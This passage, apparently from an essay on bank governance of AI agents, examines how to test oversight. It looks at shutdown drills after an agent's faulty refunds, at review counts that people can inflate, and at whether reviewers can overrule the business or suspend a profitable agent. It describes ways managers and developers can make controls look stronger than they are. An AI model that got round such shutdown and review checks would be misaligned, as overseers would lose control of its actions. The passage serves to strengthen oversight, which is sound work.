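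| 10:40 | The payment system finishes the refunds already in its queue |

The fault lasted 100 minutes and produced about 67 wrong refunds, yet the bank could truthfully report that the duty officer shut the agent down in two minutes. A drill that begins with a phone call to the duty officer would leave out the slowest part, noticing the fault.

Managers can also shorten the drill's shutdown time by announcing the drill in advance, holding it when every engineer is at work, or using a test copy with an empty payment queue. An unannounced drill on a Saturday night would be more informative. A fast shutdown doesn't show that employees can handle disputes without the agent, so the bank should sometimes keep it off for a day.

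Counting the deployments that reviewers refused or changed takes less work, because the bank already has the records, but a low count is hard to interpret. Developers who expect a strict review may remove dangerous permissions before they submit a design, so a very effective review team could refuse almost no designs.

Developers can also inflate the count of changes made through review. A team that wants a $5,000 payment limit can ask for $10,000 and let the reviewers cut it in half. Auditors should therefore check what the business needed as well as what the team requested. They should also look at the running agent three months later to see whether it includes the change. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan's reviewers asked for an automated VaR model, and the bank never built it.

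The last test is whether reviewers can overrule the business. An auditor can list every written disagreement between them from the past two years and record who won. Nine wins out of 12 for the reviewers suggests real authority, unless the three losses concerned the only three agents that can pay customers. The auditor should weigh each dispute by what the agent could do, and count an approval with unmet conditions as a loss for the reviewers.

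Written disputes leave out the objections that reviewers never raised because they expected to lose. Private interviews may reveal some of these, and so may asking who decides the reviewers' pay and promotions. People may find fewer faults in the work of those who reward them, as Rice and Weber's finding about auditors' other fees suggests. To test the reviewers' authority, the bank can also have one of them suspend a profitable agent for an hour on an ordinary workday, without asking the payments department first, and see whether anyone switches it back on.
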